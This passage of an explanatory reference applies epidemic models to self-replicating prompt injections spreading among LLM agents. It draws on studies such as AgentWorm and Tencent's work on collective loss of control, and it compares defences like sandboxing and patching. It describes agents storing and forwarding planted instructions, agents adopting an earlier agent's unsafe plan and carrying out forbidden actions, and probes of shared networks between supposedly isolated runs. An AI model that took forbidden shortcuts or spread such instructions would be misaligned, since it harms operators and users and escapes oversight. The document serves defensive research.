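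To use the SIS formula, the researchers had to turn their per-cycle figures into continuous rates. Take Kimi-K2.5. Five contacts with a 40% chance of success give two new infections per infected agent, so early in the outbreak the number of infected agents triples in a cycle if nobody cleans any. A quantity that grows at a continuous rate β multiplies by e^β in one cycle, so β is ln 3, or 1.10. In general, with k contacts per cycle,

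β = ln(1 + k × success)

The cleanup rate follows in the same way. If operators clean a share g of infected agents per cycle, 1 − g of them remain, and the continuous rate is

γ = −ln(1 − g)

The recovery rate γ is 0.051 when operators clean 5% per cycle and 0.693 when they clean half. The table gives the resulting endemic level, 1 − γ/β, for all five models. These levels agree with the ranges in *AgentWorm*, which are 95% to 97% with 5% cleaning and 37% to 58% with 50% cleaning.

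| Model | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts | New infections per infected agent in the first cycle | Endemic level, 5% cleaned per cycle | Endemic level, 50% cleaned per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 4.2 | 97% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 3.9 | 97% | 56% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 2.8 | 96% | 48% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 2.8 | 96% | 48% |
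| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 2.0 | 95% | 37% |

With 5% cleanup, the operator's choice of model makes almost no difference to the final level of infection and changes the speed only a little. Starting from one infected agent, the outbreak reaches half its endemic level in about 6.6 cycles with Minimax-M2.5 and about 10 with Kimi-K2.5 (calculated for this reference). Cutting the success rate by more than half therefore delays this point by three or four cycles.

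The number of contacts matters more. Suppose each infected agent contacts only one other per cycle, and the success rate is the overall 63%. A hundred infected agents then infect 63 more. If operators clean half of the 163, about 82 are left, so the infection shrinks every cycle and dies out. In the formula, β is ln 1.63, or 0.49, which is below the cleanup rate of 0.69. No attack could pass this threshold with one contact per cycle, because even a 100% success rate would only double the number of infected agents before operators halved it. With two contacts, the hundred become 226 before cleanup and 113 after it, and the infection persists at about 15%.

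This threshold depends on which infected agents the projection assumes operators clean. If they clean half of the agents that were infected when the cycle began but none of those infected during it, 50 of the original 100 remain and 63 new ones join them, so the outbreak grows by 13% per cycle. Whether one contact per cycle is safe at this cleanup rate therefore depends on how quickly operators notice new infections.

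The figures in *AgentWorm* label k × success as R0, which can mislead readers. This product is the number of new infections one agent causes per cycle, whereas R0 counts all the infections it causes before somebody cleans it. With one contact per cycle, the product would be 0.63, and an infection with an R0 of 0.63 dies out. But when operators clean only 5% of infected agents per cycle, the projected outbreak settles at about 90%, because an agent stays infected for many cycles. The ratio β/γ corresponds to R0, and the study does use it for the threshold. With five contacts per cycle, β/γ ranges from 21 to 32 at the low cleanup rate and from 1.6 to 2.4 at the high one (the second range was calculated for this reference).

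### Measured and assumed inputs

Only the success rates in this projection come from experiments. The researchers assumed the number of contacts, the cleanup rate and even mixing, meaning every agent is equally likely to contact every other. They also assumed all 40,000 agents run the same model and have the same chance of infection. An interaction cycle has no fixed length, so the projection doesn't show whether an outbreak would take hours or months.

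The result depends mostly on the assumed numbers, which weakens the case for forecasting. At a 5% cleanup rate, replacing the most vulnerable model with the most resistant one lowers the endemic level by less than two percentage points. Raising the cleanup rate to 50% lowers it by about 40 points for the most vulnerable model and almost 60 for the most resistant.

The measured part also depends on what counts as a contact and as a success. If each contact allows one attempt instead of three, the endemic level for Kimi-K2.5 at the high cleanup rate falls from 37% to about 7%. But an agent can spread the instruction without carrying out the harmful task. Kimi-K2.5 often refused the task after a restart but passed the instruction on in 55% of trials, and using that rate gives an endemic level of about 48%. (The endemic levels are calculations for this reference.) *Collective Loss of Control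 in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which builds a similar epidemic model, accordingly treats R0 as something to estimate for each deployment rather than read off a single-step benchmark.

The AgentWorm researchers expect slower spread and lower success per hop in practice. In real channels, a constant flow of other messages makes the malicious one less prominent in what an agent reads. People in the channel may notice an odd request to change a configuration file and step in. Some operators restrict what their agents can do, although few of the public configurations the researchers surveyed included such restrictions. Platforms may also shorten, reformat or block messages. Each of these factors would lower the success rate or the number of contacts, or raise the cleanup rate. None of them makes the equations wrong, and a supporter of forecasting could reply that they are just more things to measure.

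### From small groups to larger ones

A fairer test of forecasting is to fit a model to small outbreaks and see whether it predicts larger ones. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) comes closest to this. It simulates offices and households where each person has a private assistant running in OpenClaw. The assistants interact only through files that their users exchange, and an instruction spreads if an assistant stores it in memory and later puts it into a new file. In the main experiments, the attack also relied on an outside, attacker-controlled service, so it would fail wherever operators block such connections.

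The researchers ran each of 36 small scenarios, with 3 to 12 assistants, twice with each of four models. Many chains of infection stopped only because the scenario ended, so the researchers corrected for this when they estimated the chance that a chain that had reached a given hop would reach the next. The chance was 71% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 84% for Kimi-K2.6, 93% for GPT-OSS-120B and 98% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If these chances stay constant from hop to hop, about 7% of outbreaks with Luna and 87% of those with DeepSeek-V4-Pro would reach an eighth hop (calculated for this reference).

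They then ran larger scenarios with 30 assistants, three of which received an infected file at the start. Chains reached eight hops, further than the small scenarios allowed, and the researchers judged this consistent with the extrapolated curves. The models also ranked in the same order as before. The infection reached 60% to 80% of assistants with Luna, 77% to 97% with Kimi-K2.6, and 90% to 100% with the other two. With only three large runs per model, this is a rough check, but it does test a prediction about larger outbreaks made from data on smaller ones. AgentWorm's projection was never tested this way.

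The large runs also gave a direct estimate of the reproduction number (R0), as each assistant infected early on infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. With three of 30 agents infected at the start, the SIR model predicts that about 57% of agents will eventually be infected if R0 is 1.3, and about 85% if it is 2.1 (calculations for this reference). The observed range was 60% to 100%, so the model roughly matches the size of the outbreaks but somewhat underestimates the largest ones. Part of the reason may be that infected files stay in circulation. One file in a DeepSeek-V4-Pro run was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it.

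The timing fits less well. Infections grew roughly in a straight line, by about one assistant every two time steps, whereas the SIR and SIS models predict exponential growth at first. The researchers attribute this to how rarely a clean assistant comes across an infected file. An increase from three infected assistants to 30 is also little more than three doublings, so an exponential phase would have been hard to see. Transmission was also very uneven, with more than half of the infected assistants infecting nobody and the most prolific fifth causing 69% of transmissions.

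Simulated outbreaks don't always follow the standard curves either, even when agents mix freely. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) fitted both models to the spread of alarm among language-model agents in a simulated evacuation. In neither model could a single pair of transmission and recovery rates reproduce both phases of the outbreak, and the SIR curve typically missed the observed share of alarmed agents by about 13 percentage points. Alarm may spread by different rules from a prompt injection, since it isn't a self-replicating instruction. But the test was favorable to the models, because the agents moved about freely, which is when these equations should work best, and the researchers were fitting curves to an outbreak that had already happened, which is easier than forecasting one.

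## The case for using the models to find thresholds rather than to forecast

A model that is wrong about the timing or final size of an outbreak can still be right about whether it grows, which depends on whether R0 is above 1. The more modest case for epidemic models is that operators should use them to find what raises R0 above 1 and to compare defences by how much each one lowers it, rather than to predict how many agents an outbreak will infect.

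If all agents are alike, R0 depends only on the number of readers multiplied by the chance that each one adopts the instruction and passes it on. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* points out that making a model ten times harder to infect gains nothing if its messages also reach ten times as many readers. If the chance is 10%, a report with three readers is far below the threshold and a forum with 200 readers is far above it. Both conclusions hold even if the true chance is 5% or 15%, although a forecast of the number infected would change a lot.

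### Seeds and contagion

The fullest statement of this view for AI agents is *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, published in September 2026 by Zhuque Lab, a security group at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Reports of OpenAI agents coordinating through message boards, including during the Hugging Face break-in, prompted the study. It covers both planted attacks and unsafe plans that agents form themselves. An agent on an ordinary task may decide to take a forbidden shortcut, and another agent that picks up its work may continue with the same plan. The plan can spread this way without containing any instruction to copy itself.

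The model tracks sessions, each of which is one agent working in one context. It adds an exposed state to the SIR model's susceptible, infected and recovered states. An exposed session has received part of an unsafe plan but hasn't acted on it, and becomes infected if it does. In most disease models with an exposed state, everyone exposed eventually becomes infectious, but here the agent may reject the plan. A session recovers when the agent corrects itself or when an operator resets or isolates the session. Recovery gives no lasting immunity, because the language model's weights never change and a reset session is susceptible again.

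The researchers separate the chance that a session starts misbehaving on its own from the chance that it adopts another session's misbehaviour. They call the first event a mutation, and it can seed an outbreak. If each decision has an independent chance p of going wrong, the chance of at least one mutation in M decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^M. If p is one in 100,000 and agents make 100,000 decisions a day, that chance is 63% over a day and 99.9% over a week (calculated for this reference). Failures are probably not independent, because agents share models and prompts, so mutations may come in clusters.

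R0 doesn't depend on the seed rate. Halving the seed rate halves the number of outbreaks but doesn't change their average size. Halving the contacts, the chance of adoption or the duration of an infection halves R0. Below the threshold, one seed leads on average to 1/(1 − R0) infected sessions, including itself, so lowering R0 from 0.9 to 0.45 shrinks the average outbreak from ten sessions to fewer than two (also calculated for this reference). This result is useful to an operator who can't estimate the seed rate.

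### The next-generation matrix

Companies often run several models, and an average over all of them can hide the route by which an infection grows. When groups differ in susceptibility, as *Mathematical epidemiology*, a review of the field, explains, epidemiologists count the new infections in each group separately and put the counts in a next-generation matrix. Each entry is the expected number of agents of type b that one infected agent of type a infects directly. In the Tencent study, the entry is

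K_ba = (λ_ab/γ_a) × q_ab

Here λ_ab is the rate at which an infected agent of type a passes its work to agents of type b, 1/γ_a is the average time that agent stays infected, and q_ab is the chance that the recipient adopts the plan. R0 is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which infections eventually multiply from one generation to the next.

Take a company with a resistant model that adopts an unsafe plan 10% of the time and a vulnerable model that adopts it 50% of the time. Before cleanup, an infected resistant agent passes work to two resistant and two vulnerable agents. An infected vulnerable agent passes work to three resistant agents and one vulnerable agent. (All the numbers in this example are invented, and the results were calculated for this reference.)

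| New infections among | Caused by one resistant agent | Caused by one vulnerable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant agents | 2 × 10% = 0.2 | 3 × 10% = 0.3 |
| Vulnerable agents | 2 × 50% = 1.0 | 1 × 50% = 0.5 |

If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, then

R0 = [a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)]/2

which comes to 0.92, so an outbreak dies out. It may not look that way at first. One infected resistant agent causes 1.2 infections on average, and the next generations have 1.04, 0.97 and 0.89. Somebody who counted only the first agent's infections would conclude that the outbreak was growing.

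Adding up all the generations gives the expected size of the outbreak. The sum is (1 − K)⁻¹, where 1 is the identity matrix, and it reduces to 1/(1 − R0) when there is only one type of agent. An outbreak reaches 15 agents on average if it starts with a resistant agent and 11 if it starts with a vulnerable one, because the resistant agent passes more work to vulnerable agents.

If resistant agents passed work to one vulnerable agent instead of two, R0 would be 0.77 and the average outbreak would have about four agents. If they passed work to three, R0 would be 1.04 and the infection could take off, even though neither type of agent could sustain it alone. The entries for spread within each type are only 0.2 and 0.5, so a company that tested the two types separately would pass both.

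*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives a general test for this situation. If a and d are both below 1, R0 is above 1 exactly when bc is greater than (1 − a)(1 − d). In the paper's invented example, the two types have internal values of 0.75 and 0.45, and infection between them raises R0 to 1.09. Better isolation and faster removal lower it to 0.38. The paper uses these numbers to compare designs, not to predict damage.

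### What Tencent measured

To estimate how readily agents adopt unsafe plans, the researchers built a benchmark of 20 simulated workplace scenarios, such as releasing software, handling patient data or approving refunds. The tested agent received each scenario in three forms: as a normal task, as a direct request to do something forbidden, and as unfinished work in which an earlier agent had already accepted that request. The researchers generated the unfinished work with a Qwen model modified to weaken its refusals. A protected log recorded whether the tested agent carried out the forbidden action.

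The main results cover four routes, meaning models as particular providers serve them.

| Route | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after an unsafe history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |

The 95% comes from the same weakened Qwen model that wrote the histories, so it doesn't fairly represent an ordinary product. The other three models are more informative, with harm rates 30 to 45 percentage points higher after an unsafe history than after a direct request for the same action. A developer who tested only direct requests would therefore badly underestimate adoption.

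If every agent that did harm also passed its history on, DeepSeek would reach the threshold at about 1.2 handoffs per infected agent and GLM-5.3-Flash at 2.5 (calculated for this reference). But the benchmark didn't test whether agents pass anything on. It also ran each scenario only once per condition, so a single scenario moves a rate by five percentage points. Zero harmful runs out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of almost 14%, so the frequency of seeds is more or less unknown.

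A low harm rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is resistant. When given only the first quarter, half or three quarters of a history, DeepSeek did no harm, while GLM-5.3-Flash did harm in 5% to 20% of runs. With complete histories, DeepSeek did harm more often than GLM-5.3-Flash. But DeepSeek didn't finish any of its 60 partial-history runs safely, as 22 timed out and 38 were left unresolved. Counting these runs as recoveries would greatly overestimate the recovery rate, γ.

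In the other part of the study, the researchers audited 14 deployment cases from public code for testing agents, looking for ways that supposedly separate runs could exchange information. They mostly read code and configuration files, but also ran five probes. With mini-SWE-agent, a program for running coding agents, they could read three test markers in one isolated environment from another because both had joined the same default network. Turning off the receiving environment's network blocked this access. The same kind of attempt failed in Harbor, a similar program that gives each project its own network.

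This part of the threshold approach seems useful now, because an operator can look for such a path and close it without knowing any rates. But in the probe, the researchers gave the receiving environment the sender's address, and no AI model took part. The probe therefore showed that a path existed but didn't test whether agents would find or use it.

The study did not measure how often agents make contact, how quickly they recover or whether an infection continues through a chain of agents. The matrix therefore has no measured entries, and the study gives no value of R0 for any real system.

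### Cures that spread

Threshold models can also describe a cure that spreads from agent to agent. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents such a cure for the image-sharing agents of *Agent Smith*. A few guarded agents inspect the images they receive. When one detects the harmful image, it creates a harmless image that other agents will prefer to pick, and this image spreads through ordinary conversation. An agent is protected until the harmless image drops out of its album, so immunity is temporary.

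Let c be the fraction of cured agents, with s and i the clean and infected fractions. In a conversation, a cured agent that asks the question converts a clean partner with probability δ and an infected partner with probability ε. An infected questioner converts a cured partner back with probability η. If agents never lose either image,

dc/dt = c[δs + (ε − η)i]/2

If ε is larger than η, the right-hand side stays positive until no clean or infected agents are left. The cure therefore eventually reaches every agent if it converts infected agents faster than the infection converts cured ones. How easily the harmful image infects clean agents affects how many get infected first, but not this result. Ma and colleagues also require the cure to outpace infection among clean agents, which isn't necessary for eventual recovery under this equation.

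Recovery can be slow even when the condition is met. Once every agent is either infected or cured, raising the cured share from 3% to 97% takes about 28 rounds if ε exceeds η by 0.5, and about 139 rounds if the difference is 0.1 (calculations for this reference).

Wu and colleagues tested the cure on 128 agents, four of them guarded, for 64 rounds. Without the cure, the infected share peaked at 99% or more. With it, the share peaked at 55% to 78%, depending on the attack, and fell to between 0% and 3% by round 50. The infection declined, as the model predicted, but 84% to 92% of the agents had been infected at some point by round 32, so the threshold offers little reassurance to an operator who cares about harm done before the decline.

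In the foresight-guided defence of Ma and colleagues, the album cleanup mentioned earlier, each agent cleans its own album. To check for infection, an agent privately simulates its coming conversations under several personas. A healthy agent picks varied images, while an infected one keeps picking the same image and giving similar answers. An agent that finds signs of infection deletes its newest image or locates the harmful one by repeatedly splitting its album in half.

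In their comparison, also with 128 agents and 64 rounds, infection peaked at about 95% to 100% of agents in most tests with the spreading cure, compared with a maximum of about 5% with local cleanup. But local cleanup ran on every agent, and in most tests it removed the planted images before the first conversation. The spreading cure is meant for a defender who controls only a few agents, so the comparison somewhat favors local cleanup. Both methods also had side effects. The spreading cure reduced the variety of images that agents picked to between 69% and 78% of normal, and in a separate test local cleanup deleted about a fifth of the harmless images.

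The threshold for local cleanup is an example of a result that doesn't need precise inputs. In the Agent Smith equation, the infection dies out if each infected agent has a better than 50% chance of cleaning itself each round, even if every transmission succeeds. Ma and colleagues detected 88% to 100% of infected agents, depending on the attack, and removed 97.7% of planted images in another test. Multiplying the lower detection rate by the removal rate gives a γ of about 0.86 and an R0 of 0.58 (calculated for this reference). R0 would stay below 1 even if detection fell to a little over half.

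### Unknown inputs and the ranking of defences

No one has measured such a margin for most systems, which leads to the objection that a threshold is useless if its inputs are unknown. *AgentWorm* assumed its contact and cleanup rates. In the example with two models, one extra handoff raised R0 from 0.92 to 1.04, and few companies know their number of handoffs that precisely.

Researchers can estimate some inputs from small experiments. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a study of how errors spread through teams of agents, fitted a transmission rate and a recovery rate to groups of five agents, with 20 trials for each way of connecting them. The fitted curves followed the observed ones, but a good fit was easy to get because each curve had two adjustable rates and only four points to match. The study also fitted the rates separately for each network, so it doesn't show whether rates from one network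 would hold in another.

Another option is to skip the separate rates and count how many others each infected assistant infects. In the simulated offices of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the average later fell below 1 as clean assistants ran out, so a count that started late would have made the system look safe. Operators also can't count infections in a live system until an outbreak is under way.

A better reply from defenders of the threshold approach is that a model can rank defences correctly even when its inputs are wrong. Suppose one defence halves the chance of adoption and another cuts it by 30%. The first gives the lower R0 whatever the contact and cleanup rates are, because an error in either rate changes both R0 values by the same factor. The operator can therefore choose the better defence even without knowing whether it will bring R0 below 1.

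The ranking is less reliable when defences act on different parts of the system. In the two-model example, halving the handoffs from resistant to vulnerable agents lowers R0 to 0.765, and halving infections among vulnerable agents lowers it to 0.773. If each vulnerable agent infects 0.2 resistant agents instead of 0.3, the same defences lower R0 to 0.70 and 0.67 respectively, so the order reverses. These are again calculations for this reference. Choosing the wrong defence would do little harm, because the two were almost equally effective in both cases.

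A more serious reversal appears in *INFA-Guard* (2026), which tested seven defences for groups of agents. In one experiment, the researchers ran the same defences on two models, attacked the agents' memory and measured the attack success rate after three rounds of interaction.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 44.0% |
| INFA-Guard | 6.1% | 8.7% |
| G-safeguard | 18.0% | 13.3% |
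| AgentSafe | 24.3% | 47.7% |
| AgentXposed-Kick | 25.3% | 44.0% |
| Inspector | 25.5% | 34.0% |
| AgentXposed-Guide | 27.0% | 46.0% |
| Challenger | 28.0% | 54.3% |

AgentSafe was slightly better than Inspector on GPT-4o-mini but almost 14 points worse on Qwen3-235B. Challenger lowered attack success on GPT-4o-mini but made Qwen3-235B more vulnerable than it was with no defence. If an operator has a Qwen3-235B deployment with an R0 of 1.2 and assumes that Challenger lowers adoption by the same proportion as it lowered attack success on GPT-4o-mini, the estimated R0 is 0.88, which is below the threshold of 1. Using the proportional change measured on Qwen3-235B instead gives an R0 of 1.48 (calculated for this reference).

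The reply therefore works for errors that affect all defences equally, such as a wrong contact rate, but not for the assumption that a defence works equally well on every model. The same two defences still ranked highest on both models, and each cut the attack success rate by more than half on both. An operator could reasonably rely on a gap that large when choosing what to try first, but would need to test defences with closer results on the model it runs.

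## The case that deliberate patching breaks the analogy

Unlike a person recovering from measles, an AI agent becomes protected only when a vendor or operator decides to change something. The SIRS equations represent these changes with a constant patch rate p, as if some agents were patched every day. The objection is that real patching isn't steady, so the model is wrong about the factor that most affects how an outbreak ends.

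Developers can patch an agent before any infection occurs. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits found 24 vulnerabilities when it audited OpenClaw, the personal-agent program that the AgentWorm researchers attacked, and OpenClaw's developers responded by fixing all the actionable ones in new releases.

If agents use a model hosted on the vendor's computers, the vendor can also replace that model for every customer on the same afternoon. By contrast, with a constant patch rate and a mean time to patch of 15 days, it takes about ten days to protect half the agents and 35 days to protect 90%, even if no protection lapses in the meantime (calculated for this reference).

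People who run agents on their own machines may never get the patch. Poireault (2026) reported in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* that, according to the firm Pillar Security, the makers of OpenCode, a coding agent, had silently fixed a critical flaw, leaving vulnerable users unaware of the risk. Users who don't know about a fix have little reason to hurry to install it.

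Finally, operators are likely to patch quickly during a well-publicised outbreak and slowly in a quiet year, so p depends on the level of infection it is meant to reduce.

One reply is that vaccination is deliberate too. Epidemiologists have modelled government vaccination schedules, parents' refusals, and the rise in demand when a disease is in the news. *Pulse vaccination in a SIR model* (Maurício de Carvalho and Rodrigues, 2023) distinguishes constant vaccination, such as the tuberculosis vaccine for newborns, from pulse vaccination, such as periodic polio campaigns, and from mixtures of the two. A modeller can replace the constant patch rate with whichever pattern fits, but some patterns change the results much more than others.

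One of them makes the standard model look too pessimistic. The patching term in SIRS, like most vaccines, protects only those not yet infected. But if a vendor retrains a hosted model to ignore an instruction, agents that already carry the instruction should also stop passing it on. In the earlier example with R0 of 3, five-day infections and 30-day protection, the mean time to patch could then be as long as 21 days, rather than 15, and still end the infection (calculated for this reference).

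### Patching in response to infections

Suppose operators patch faster when they see more infections, so that p = a × i, where a is the strength of the response. If a is 10 per day and 1% of agents are infected, p is 0.1 per day, which means a mean time to patch of ten days. Substituting a × i for p in the SIRS equations gives the endemic level

i* = ω(1 − 1/R0)/(γ + ω + a/R0)

In the same example, patching lowers the endemic level from 9.5% to about 0.6%, and the first wave peaks at about 2% of agents instead of 30%. These are calculations for this reference, and they assume that operators respond instantly.

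However, i* stays above zero no matter how large a is. When the first infected agent appears, i and the patch rate p are both almost zero, so the infection starts to spread as it would if nobody patched. Later, as infections become rare, operators patch less, and the patch rate settles at about 0.062 per day, just below the critical rate of 0.067 that would end the infection. With a stronger response, fewer infections keep operators patching at nearly that rate, but the response never pushes them past it.

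*Statistical physics of vaccination* (2016), a review, shows that this doesn't depend on the particular formula. If uptake of a vaccine at birth depends partly on how common the infection is, elimination is possible only if the baseline uptake that doesn't depend on it is already above the threshold. In the example, operators would have to patch agents at 0.067 per day even when they had seen no infections for months.

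There is some evidence that people behave this way. The review describes how uptake of the whooping cough vaccine in England and Wales fell abruptly during a scare in the mid-1970s. Large epidemics followed, and uptake eventually recovered.

Public authorities can supply the baseline. *The Interplay of Public Intervention and Private Choices* (d’Onofrio, Manfredi and Poletti, 2012) adds a health service to a model of parents' vaccination decisions. The service promotes vaccination equally strongly whether or not the disease is circulating, and in the model, enough promotion eliminates the infection. The paper applies this to measles vaccination in Italy, where national uptake rose from 56% in 1996 to 90% in 2008 after a series of public measures, although the vaccine remained voluntary. The data were too sparse to fit the behavioural parameters properly, so the paper offers a plausible explanation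 of the rise more than a test of the model. Automatic software updates could play the same role, since they continue when nobody is worried.

In a small deployment, reactive patching may also succeed by luck. At 0.6%, a company with 1,000 agents has about six infected ones, which could easily all be cleared by chance. But patching would then stop too, and two months later only about 14% of the agents protected on that day would still be protected (calculated for this reference). The company would be almost as exposed to the next copy of the instruction as it was before.

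### Late responses

So far the operators have known today's infected fraction. If they respond instead to the infected fraction of some days ago, they patch too little while an outbreak grows and keep patching hard after it has shrunk. In the example with a of 10 per day, the waves of infection still die away if the delay is short, but they continue indefinitely once it exceeds about nine days. Near that point they come roughly 66 days apart. (Both figures were calculated for this reference and assume that the delay is always the same length.)

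The review gives a similar example for a disease like measles, in which vaccination needs to cover about 93% of newborns. Parents respond to infections after an average delay of four months. Uptake reaches 96% when people are frightened but averages below 80% over the long run, and epidemics return about every 12 years. The waves persist only if the response is strong and the delay is neither very short nor very long.

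Early in an outbreak there may be no patch. Vuong, Lee and Eun (2025), in *Effective Delayed Patching for Transient Malware Control on Networks*, argue that models with a fixed recovery rate are invalid at this stage, because it can take days or weeks to identify how malware gets in, let alone fix it. They cite Google's Project Zero figure that vendors take 15 days on average to patch a vulnerability that attackers are already using. In the example, infections at first grow exponentially at a rate of 0.4 per day, so one infected agent in a large deployment would become about 400 in 15 days (calculated for this reference). The 15-day average is for ordinary software, and an AI vendor might block a known piece of text much faster than it could retrain a model.

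A delay also changes which agents are worth patching. If patches take effect immediately, Vuong and colleagues find it best to protect the direct neighbours of infected machines. If patches take longer, those neighbours will probably be infected before the patches work, so it is better to protect a ring of machines further out. In *Internet malware propagation*, Ghosh and Kumar (2026) fitted a model with relapse to data on Windows malware and found that the number of infections an intervention prevents falls exponentially with the delay before it starts.

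### Patching in pulses

A patch to a hosted model protects all the agents that share it at once, but they can all become vulnerable again at once if an attacker finds a wording the patch doesn't cover. Two deployments can therefore have the same average coverage but very different risks.

Suppose β is 0.6 and γ is 0.2 per day. In the first deployment, 75% of agents are protected at all times. Early infections change at a rate of 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.2, or −0.05 per day, so they shrink to about 14% of their starting number over 40 days. In the second, every agent is protected for 30 days and none is for the next ten. Infections fall at a rate of 0.2 per day and then grow at a rate of 0.4 per day, so after 40 days they are also at about 14% of their starting number.

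But if the instruction arrives just as protection lapses, infections in the second deployment grow about 55-fold before the next patch, from ten agents to about 550. Over the 40 days, the second deployment has about 800 new infections, compared with 26 in the first (calculated for this report, assuming the deployment is large enough that susceptible agents don't run short). Comparing only the start and end of the cycle would make the two deployments look equally safe.

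The threshold rule still works fairly well when protection is renewed in pulses, but it has to use the average susceptible fraction. An infection shrinks over a full cycle if R0 multiplied by that average is below 1. If protection wanes at the usual rate, with a mean of 30 days, a vendor must renew it for every agent at once at least every 26 days to end an infection with R0 of 3. If each update misses a random fifth of the unprotected agents, the interval has to shrink to about 19 days. (These intervals were also calculated for this reference.) Maurício de Carvalho and Rodrigues likewise found that coverage and the interval between pulses together determine whether an infection persists in their model, where vaccination gives permanent immunity. They also proved that the infection can behave chaotically when the transmission rate varies with the seasons, which would rule out long forecasts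 even if the parameters were well known.

Irregular timing doesn't remove the threshold either. Zotsa Ngoufack (2026), in *Stochastic epidemic models with pulse vaccination, varying infectivity and waning immunity*, proves that when vaccination happens at random times and protection can wane, an infection dies out below a threshold and persists above it. But in this model each individual's vaccination dates are independent of everyone else's, so it fits operators who update their agents on their own schedules better than a vendor that updates all of them at once.

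### Agents that patches never reach

A constant patch rate gives every agent the same chance of protection each day. If some agents never get a patch, the infection can persist among them even if all the others are fully protected. With an R0 of 3 and even mixing, this happens once more than a third of agents are permanently unprotected.

An infection can persist with fewer unprotected agents if they talk disproportionately to one another, as users of the same self-hosted program might. Suppose they are only 10% of all agents but have half their contacts among themselves. Each infected agent then infects 1.5 others in the group, and the infection persists even though 90% of agents are protected (calculated for this reference). Under the SIRS formula, protecting two thirds of agents would be enough to stop it.

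*AgentWorm* has some evidence on how uneven protection is. In April 2026, the researchers collected every OpenClaw configuration file they could find through a public GitHub search. Of the 104 files they found, 82 remained after they removed duplicates and files that could not be parsed. They checked these for two controls that come with OpenClaw. One restricts the commands an agent can run. The other, a sandbox, confines the agent's tools to a temporary container, so that changes to its files disappear when the session ends. Only three of the 82 files restricted commands, and none turned on the sandbox.

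Most of the operators had taken some security precautions. Of the 36 files that were backups of somebody's own configuration, 29 required authentication from anyone connecting to the agent. Authentication keeps strangers out but doesn't protect against a malicious message in a conversation the agent has already joined.

The researchers then tested both controls on four models, with 180 trials for each condition.

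| Control | Instruction stored | Harmful task carried out | Instruction passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Commands restricted | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting commands stopped the harm but had almost no effect on infection, because OpenClaw writes to files through a separate tool that the restriction doesn't cover. The agents became asymptomatic carriers. The attack success rate fell to zero because an attack counts as successful only if the agent also carries out the harmful task. A modeller who used that rate as the chance of transmission would wrongly conclude that R0 was zero. Using the share of agents that passed the instruction on instead, the earlier projection with five contacts per cycle and 5% cleanup gives an endemic level of about 97% with or without the restriction (calculated for this reference).

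The sandbox does stop the cycle, but most operators would have to turn it on. Take the same five contacts and assume that operators clean half the infected agents per cycle, including those infected during it. A hundred infected agents infect 380 others if nobody has a sandbox, so the outbreak shrinks only if at least 74% of agents have one. If operators clean only 5% per cycle, the figure is almost 99%. (Both were calculated for this reference.)

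Public files are a rough guide to real deployments. Almost half of the 104 were templates, and only 14 were active deployments, while there are more than 40,000 installations. None of the 14 used a sandbox, but even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with up to 23% of deployments using one (calculated for this reference, using a 95% interval). The sample isn't random, because a company with a security team is probably less likely to publish its configuration. The survey does show that the default setting matters, and the default hasn't changed much. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, has a new sandbox for untrusted code that is also off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026).

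Some protection is only partial. The AgentWorm paper also tested written security rules like those OpenClaw users recommend to one another. The most specific rules lowered the attack success rate from 65% to 37%. If transmission fell in the same proportion, an R0 of 3 would become 1.7 (calculated for this reference), so giving these rules to every agent would slow an outbreak without preventing it.

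### Operators who rely on others

Operators may also leave agents unprotected on purpose, because protecting them takes time. *AgentWorm* cites an OpenClaw user who relaxed the approval setting after finding that approving the agent's commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day. An operator can save that time at little risk if enough others protect their agents.

*Decentralized Protection Strategies against SIS Epidemics in Networks* (2014) treats this as a game. Each computer's owner either pays a cost C for protection or risks an infection that costs H, and any computer can infect any other. An owner pays only if C is less than H multiplied by the chance of being infected. In the SIS model, if u is the fraction of computers left unprotected, each of them is infected with probability 1 − 1/(R0 × u). Owners are indifferent between paying and not paying when

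u = 1/[R0(1 − C/H)]

If R0 is 3 and protection costs a fifth as much as an infection, about 58% of owners pay for protection and 8% of all computers are infected at any time (calculated for this reference). Protecting 67% would end the infection, but coverage stops short of that because, beyond 58%, an unprotected owner's expected loss from infection is less than the cost of protection. As protection gets cheaper, coverage approaches 67% but doesn't pass it.

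Everybody would be better off if it did. When owners choose for themselves, the average owner bears a cost of 0.2H, either as payment or as expected damage. If somebody protected exactly two thirds of the computers and split the cost among all owners, the average would be 0.13H (calculated for this reference). *A Game Theoretic Model for Network Virus Protection* (2014) similarly describes owners who prefer not to update their antivirus software once enough others have. Self-interested protection, like patching that responds to infections, brings the infection close to elimination but does not eliminate it.

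This result assumes free-riding, in which each owner's protection makes the others less willing to pay for their own, but sometimes protection has the opposite effect. *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (2008) cites a two-computer example with two stable outcomes, in which either both owners invest or neither does. This can happen when an owner's protection is wasted if a neighbour lets the infection in. The natural remedy is then to get the owners to invest together, perhaps through insurance or a tax.

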